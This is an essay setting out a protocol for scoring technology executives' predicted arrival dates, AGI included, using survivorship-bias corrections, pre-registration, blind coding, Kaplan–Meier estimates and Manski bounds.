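| Search the same kinds of document for everyone | Famous people supply most of the claims |
| Publish the rules before looking at outcomes | Researchers adjust the rules to suit a result |
| Record reverse predictions, probabilities, conditions and silence | Only bold, simple dates get counted |
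| Have two people judge the wording without knowing the speaker or outcome | Reputation and hindsight affect the verdicts |
| Group repeated claims by person and technology | One talkative person dominates |
| Choose comparison industries by a fixed rule | Researchers pick industries for how they ended |
| Pair each claim with an outside forecast | Hard questions make good forecasters look bad |
| Keep unfulfilled claims in the calculation | Only the fastest arrivals get measured |

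### Listing people before predictions

The team first picks several census dates, such as 1 July in 2008, 2013 and 2018. For each date, it lists the founders, chief executives and chief scientists of every company that met a fixed standard at the time, such as having raised $10 million to develop the technology. The list doesn't change if a company later closes or someone later becomes famous. A 2018 list for driverless vehicles would include the leaders of Argo AI and Starsky Robotics, which both later closed, as well as those of Waymo.

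Researchers who study mutual funds had to solve the same problem. Funds that perform badly tend to close or merge into other funds, and many commercial databases covered only those still operating. Brown and colleagues (1992) showed in *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies* that this can make past performance seem to predict future performance when it doesn't. If the losers among the riskiest funds disappear, the risky funds that remain will look like consistent winners. Founders who made wild predictions and survived could look like skilled forecasters for the same reason.

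Elton, Gruber and Blake (1996), in *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, tracked all the funds that existed at the end of 1976. When a fund merged, they used the terms of the merger to calculate its return. They estimated that leaving out dead funds inflated average returns by 0.906 percentage points a year. The average fund trailed its benchmark by only about 0.7 points a year after adjusting for risk, so this bias was enough to make it appear to beat the benchmark.

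Survivorship bias also depends on how far back the data go. Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues (2002), in *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, found that it rose from 0.07 percentage points a year in one-year samples to about one point in samples longer than 15 years. A fund can usually survive one bad year but not several, so a longer sample has lost more of its weak funds. They studied 2,071 funds from 1962 to 1995, and the 725 that disappeared had trailed the survivors by about four points a year. If technology companies fail in a similar way, including the failed ones matters more for a record that starts in the 1990s than for one that starts last year.

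The team needs dead companies' predictions as well as their names. Elton, Gruber and Blake (2001), in *A First Look at the Accuracy of the CRSP Mutual Fund Database*, checked a database sold as free of survivor bias. It listed every fund but had no monthly returns for 51 of the 154 smallest funds from 1976, and 50 of those 51 had merged or closed. Anyone using the monthly data would have overstated average performance by 0.359 points a year, about 40% of the original bias.

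Their simplest remedy was to study only funds that had more than $15 million at the start of the period, since nearly all of those had complete data. This adds no survivorship bias because a fund's size is known before its performance, but the results apply only to larger funds. A minimum amount of funding would work the same way for technology companies, because the better-funded ones probably left more interviews and press releases.

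Adding back those who dropped out of the sample can also overcorrect for survivorship bias. *Reverse Survivorship Bias (Digest Summary)* (Larocco, 2013) describes a study's argument that standard corrections make funds look worse than they are. An unlucky fund is more likely to close, which leaves no later years for its luck to even out. Similarly, a founder who misses one date through bad luck may lose the company before a second prediction can come true. The team can check for this by comparing only people's first claims, which don't depend on surviving an earlier miss.

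### Searching for claims and for silence

The team next searches a fixed body of documents for each person, such as company filings, archived web pages, posts, and interviews in a named set of publications, from the two years before the census date. A famous chief executive may have given 50 interviews and a start-up founder only two. The team therefore reads the same number of documents for each person, where enough survive, so that the famous executive doesn't supply most of the claims.

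The team will find no date for some people. If it has read 20 of a person's interviews, it should record that person as silent. If no interviews survive, it should record that person's statements as missing, since the person may have predicted a date that nobody can now find.

Drug trials show how much a complete list can change the result. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* uses a review of 74 trials that companies had registered with the US Food and Drug Administration.

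Drug companies had never published the results of 23 of the 74 antidepressant trials in the FDA's data. The drugs' measured effects were between 10% and 41% smaller in that data than in the published articles. *Effectiveness of antidepressants* reports that 38 of the 74 trials found a significant benefit, and that journals had published all but one of those. Someone who read only the journals would have seen nearly every success and missed many of the failures. No regulator keeps a similar file of executives' predictions, so the team has to rely on its own search log.

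### Writing the rules first

Advance registration also stops researchers from choosing a flattering measure of success after seeing the data. *Update on Trials Registration* (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2005) restates a policy that a group of medical journal editors announced in 2004. The editors would consider a trial for publication only if its organisers had registered it before enrolling patients.

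*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, funded by one American institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with only two of the 25 published later. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones. Twelve of the later trials showed a benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, so researchers could have reported nearly half of them as successes if they had been free to choose the outcome afterwards.

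This doesn't prove that registration caused the drop. Registration separates the two periods perfectly, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have contributed. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out one alternative, that later trials compared new drugs with effective treatments instead of placebos, because the share using placebos hardly changed (60% and 64%). But they note that approvals of new cardiovascular drugs had been falling since about 1998, so the later treatments may have been less effective.

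For predictions, the registered rules would define a dated claim, convert phrases such as "a few years" into deadlines, and specify what counts as arrival. They would also name the reference classes and the main result the team will report. If scorers have to decide beforehand whose code Amodei's phrase "the code" refers to, they can't choose the reading that gives the verdict they prefer.

Registration is weaker for old predictions, because the team already knows the outcomes of many of them. The team can write the rules using a small pilot sample and then apply them unchanged to the rest. For AI executives' open claims, it can register the rules before anyone knows the outcome, as in a clinical trial.

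The team should also have no stake in the result. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Their review for the American research organisation RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, covers the main ways of forecasting AGI. It isn't a systematic review, and language models drafted most of the text, which the researchers then checked and revised.

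### Judging the wording

The coders, the people who classify each statement, need more categories than hit and miss. The statements in this table are invented.

| Statement | How to record it |
|---|---|
| "It will be on sale by 2028" | Dated claim, with a deadline at the end of 2028 |
| "Nobody will have this before 2035" | Reverse prediction, which fails if the product arrives earlier |
| "There's a 30% chance by 2028" | Probability, scored with other probabilities |
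| "Five years, if regulators approve it" | Conditional claim, judged only if they approve it |
| "Our goal is 2028" | Goal, reported separately |
| "It may be ready by 2028" | Possibility, not scored as a prediction |

Two coders independently classify each statement. They see the surrounding passage but not the speaker's name, the company or the outcome. A coder who knows a statement came from Musk may read it less charitably than the same words from Hassabis. Coders should mark any famous quotations they still recognise so that the team can check whether excluding them changes the result.

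Some agreement between coders happens by chance, which a measure called Cohen's kappa takes into account:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose the two coders judge whether each of 100 statements contains a dated claim. They agree on 85, and each says yes to about 60. If they had said yes at that rate at random, they would have agreed about 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.69, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A low value would mean that the rules are too vague and another pair of coders might produce a different record.

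People who haven't seen any of the predicted dates should decide when each technology arrived. If they are asked when driverless taxis first carried paying passengers, they can look for the earliest service that fits that description. If they knew the predicted deadline was 2020, they might be tempted to accept or reject a small pilot based on whether it would make the prediction correct.

### Repeated claims and comparison industries

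The census dates also limit repetition. If the team uses only each person's most recent claim about each technology at each census, a founder who promises the same product every month counts only once per census. Claims by different people about one technology will still succeed or fail together, so the effective number of cases remains smaller than the number of claims. To estimate the uncertainty, the team can redraw the technologies at random many times, keeping all the claims about each one together, and see how much the result varies.

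The comparison industries should be chosen as strictly as the people. One way is to take a list of emerging technologies that a magazine or investment firm published at the time, and include every entry that at least five companies were trying to build but none yet sold. Fusion and self-driving cars would have to meet the same criteria as technologies that few people now remember. Such a list favours fashionable technologies, but that matters less for AI, which is fashionable too.

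### Outside forecasts of the same event

The team should pair each executive's claim with a forecast of the same event that outsiders made at about the same time, to allow for how hard the event was to predict. If an executive said 2028, outsiders said 2036 and the product arrived in 2031, the executive was three years too early but closer than the outsiders, who were five years too late. An unexpected recession or breakthrough would affect the accuracy of both forecasts, so this comparison is fairer than a simple hit rate.

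An executive's forecast and the forecast it is compared with have to come from the same period. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median date for AGI on the forecasting website Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. An executive's forecast of 2030 would have been about 40 years earlier than the median in 2020 but only about three years earlier in 2026.

Forecasts in the reference class also have to describe the same event. Forecasting websites need a milestone that someone can check, which usually makes it narrower and easier to reach than AGI as most people understand it. Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes the websites' dates earlier than those in surveys. They add that people with a stake in AI companies could push market prices to support the story they want to tell, so an outside forecast isn't necessarily disinterested.

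Short-term claims are easier to pair. The AI Digest has run a 2026 version of the 2025 survey that Epoch AI analysed, so executives' claims about the same benchmarks or revenues could be compared with the survey responses.

### Keeping unfulfilled claims in the calculation

Some claims will still be open when the team does its analysis, just as some patients are still alive when a medical study ends. Medical researchers handle this with the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which counts each patient for as long as the study followed them. The team can use the same method for predictions, with the technology's arrival as the event and the delay ratio in place of time.

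Suppose a team has ten claims. Four came true, at delay ratios of 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and 3.0. The other six are unfulfilled and have so far reached 0.5, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6, 2.5 and 4.0. For example, a claim has reached 1.2 if an executive promised a product in five years and six years have passed without it.

At each ratio where an arrival occurred, the team counts the claims that had reached that ratio without arriving earlier. It works out what share of them remained unfulfilled, and multiplies these shares together:

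share still unfulfilled at ratio x = product of (1 − arrivals / claims still followed), over all arrivals up to x

| Delay ratio | Claims still followed | Arrivals | Share remaining at this step | Estimated share of all claims still unfulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 88% |
| 1.5 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 55% |
| 3.0 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 27% |

The claims at 0.5 and 0.8 drop out before the first row because they haven't yet reached their deadlines. The claim at 1.2 counts in the first row, where it is known to have been late, and then drops out. The median is 3.0, the ratio at which the share still unfulfilled first falls to half or less.

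Other ways of treating the six open claims give very different answers. The last column applies each median to a claim, made at the start of 2026, that something will exist in five years.

| Treatment of open claims | Median delay ratio | Corrected date |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 1.75 | Late 2034 |
| Pretend they all came true today | 1.55 | Late 2033 |
| Kaplan–Meier estimate | 3.0 | Start of 2041 |
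| Assume they will never come true | None | No date |

Leaving out the open claims makes the delays look short, because slow technologies have had less chance to arrive. But ten claims are too few for a precise estimate. The standard 95% interval for the share still unfulfilled at a ratio of 2.0 runs from about 15% to 94%, and the median of 3.0 depends on only two claims that the team could follow that far.

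The method also assumes independent censoring. A claim is censored when the team stops following it before its event occurs, and censoring is independent if the claims that drop out at a given ratio have the same prospects as those that remain. Suppose all six open claims are about AGI and the four that came true are about ordinary products. The calculation would then use the delays of ordinary products to estimate the delay for AGI. If AGI is harder to build, the estimated delay will be too short.

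Claims about a single technology break the assumption even when the set contains no ordinary products. Suppose that at the start of 2020 one founder promised a technology in five years and another promised it in 20. By the start of 2026, their claims have reached ratios of 1.2 and 0.3. If the technology arrives at the start of 2040, the final ratios will be 4 and 1. The claims still followed at high ratios are therefore mostly those with short promised waits, which will have the longest overruns. Applying their prospects to claims with longer promised waits makes the estimated delay too long. Separate estimates for short and long promised waits would reduce this error.

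A claim needs different treatment if a company promised its own product and then shut down. It should stay in the count as one that will never come true. If the claim at 1.2 were of this kind, the estimated share of claims still unfulfilled after a ratio of 3.0 would be 40% instead of 27%.

### Bounds for missing statements

Even a careful search will fail to recover some predictions. The economist Charles Manski developed a way to report what the data show without guessing what is missing. The analyst calculates the result twice, assuming first that every missing case failed and then that every one succeeded. If r is the share of claims the team could recover and judge, and h is their hit rate, then

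lowest possible hit rate = r × h

highest possible hit rate = r × h + (1 − r)

Suppose the team knows of 100 claims and can judge 80, of which 20 were hits. Then r is 0.8 and h is 25%, so the true hit rate is between 20% and 40%. The width of this range equals the share of claims that are missing, however many claims there are, so the team can narrow it only by recovering more of the missing claims or making an assumption about them. The same calculation gives the range of 20% to 63% for Mullins' forecasts.

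The bounds are wider when the estimate includes the beliefs of insiders who gave no date. Suppose a list has 60 people, of whom 20 gave a date for some technology, 15 of them before 2035. The share of all 60 who expected it before 2035 could be anything from 25% to 92%. If the team assumes that the silent people were no more optimistic than those who spoke, the upper limit falls to 75%. AI Impacts' argument about who chooses to publish supports that assumption, but an executive might also hide an early date from competitors. Reporting both ranges lets readers decide whether to accept the assumption.

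### Reporting every defensible class

There is usually more than one reasonable way to do the analysis. If the team can defend four reference classes, two ways of treating goals and two ways of choosing among repeated claims, it has 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible results and should publish all of them. If the median delay ratios range from 1.4 to 1.8, the choices hardly matter, but if they range from 1.2 to 6, a single result would mostly reflect the team's choices.

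The full set of results also shows which choice matters most. If the eight results that count goals as promises are all much worse than the eight that don't, readers can debate whether goals should count instead of debating executives' honesty. A team may also combine the classes using weights, as long as it also reports the separate results.

### Objections

One objection is that history contains too few independent cases. A complete search might find 600 claims about only 25 technologies. If the claims about each technology always succeeded or failed together, a hit rate of 40% would have a 95% margin of error of about 19 percentage points. Grouping the claims by technology shows this uncertainty but can't reduce it, and more census dates would mostly add claims about the same technologies.

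The protocol only partly solves the problem of AGI's changing meaning. Coders can preserve each executive's original wording, so that a later, easier definition doesn't turn a miss into a hit. They can also record which of three stages the executive meant. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the first existence of a capability, perhaps inside one company, from its widespread use and from its measurable effects on society. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

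If an executive never said what AGI meant, the coding team can only give the verdict under several definitions or mark the claim as impossible to score. Sarma and colleagues describe a proposed test of ten cognitive abilities on which GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Executives could adopt such a test for future predictions, but using it to grade old ones would give the executives' words a meaning they may not have intended.

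Correcting a public date by past delay ratios can work even if executives choose their dates to attract money and staff rather than to report what they believe. If past executives had similar motives, the measured delay ratios already include their exaggeration. The correction fails if today's incentives are stronger or weaker than those in the reference class. Comparing what the same people said in investor filings and on podcasts would give some idea of how much the audience affects the date.

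Predictions can also change the outcome. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, Gordon Moore's observation that computer chips improve steadily. The industry adopted it as a target, and Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". An AI executive's early date may similarly attract the investment that makes it come true. A delay ratio includes this effect for past technologies but can't separate it from foresight. The investment isn't independent evidence for the date either, because the companies that invest the most are often the ones that make the boldest predictions.

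The hardest objection is that AI may differ from every technology in the class. AI systems already help with AI research, and if they come to do most of it, progress could speed up in a way that it never could for fusion or self-driving cars. Spending is also far higher. Sarma and colleagues compare more than $300 billion a year of investment in AI infrastructure with about $500 million over a decade for the largest single project of the 1980s AI boom. Either difference could make AI arrive sooner relative to its promised dates than earlier technologies did, though a large budget doesn't guarantee that the remaining problems can be solved.

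A team could test part of this objection by comparing delay ratios for AI companies' products with those for other industries' products at a similar stage. If AI products consistently arrived closer to their promised dates, the team would have a reason to give the other industries less weight. But no one has a scored record of predicting AGI's arrival, and Sarma and colleagues warn that people who forecast well on short, precise questions may do badly on long, vague ones. An AI executive who accurately predicts next year's products could therefore still be decades wrong about AGI.
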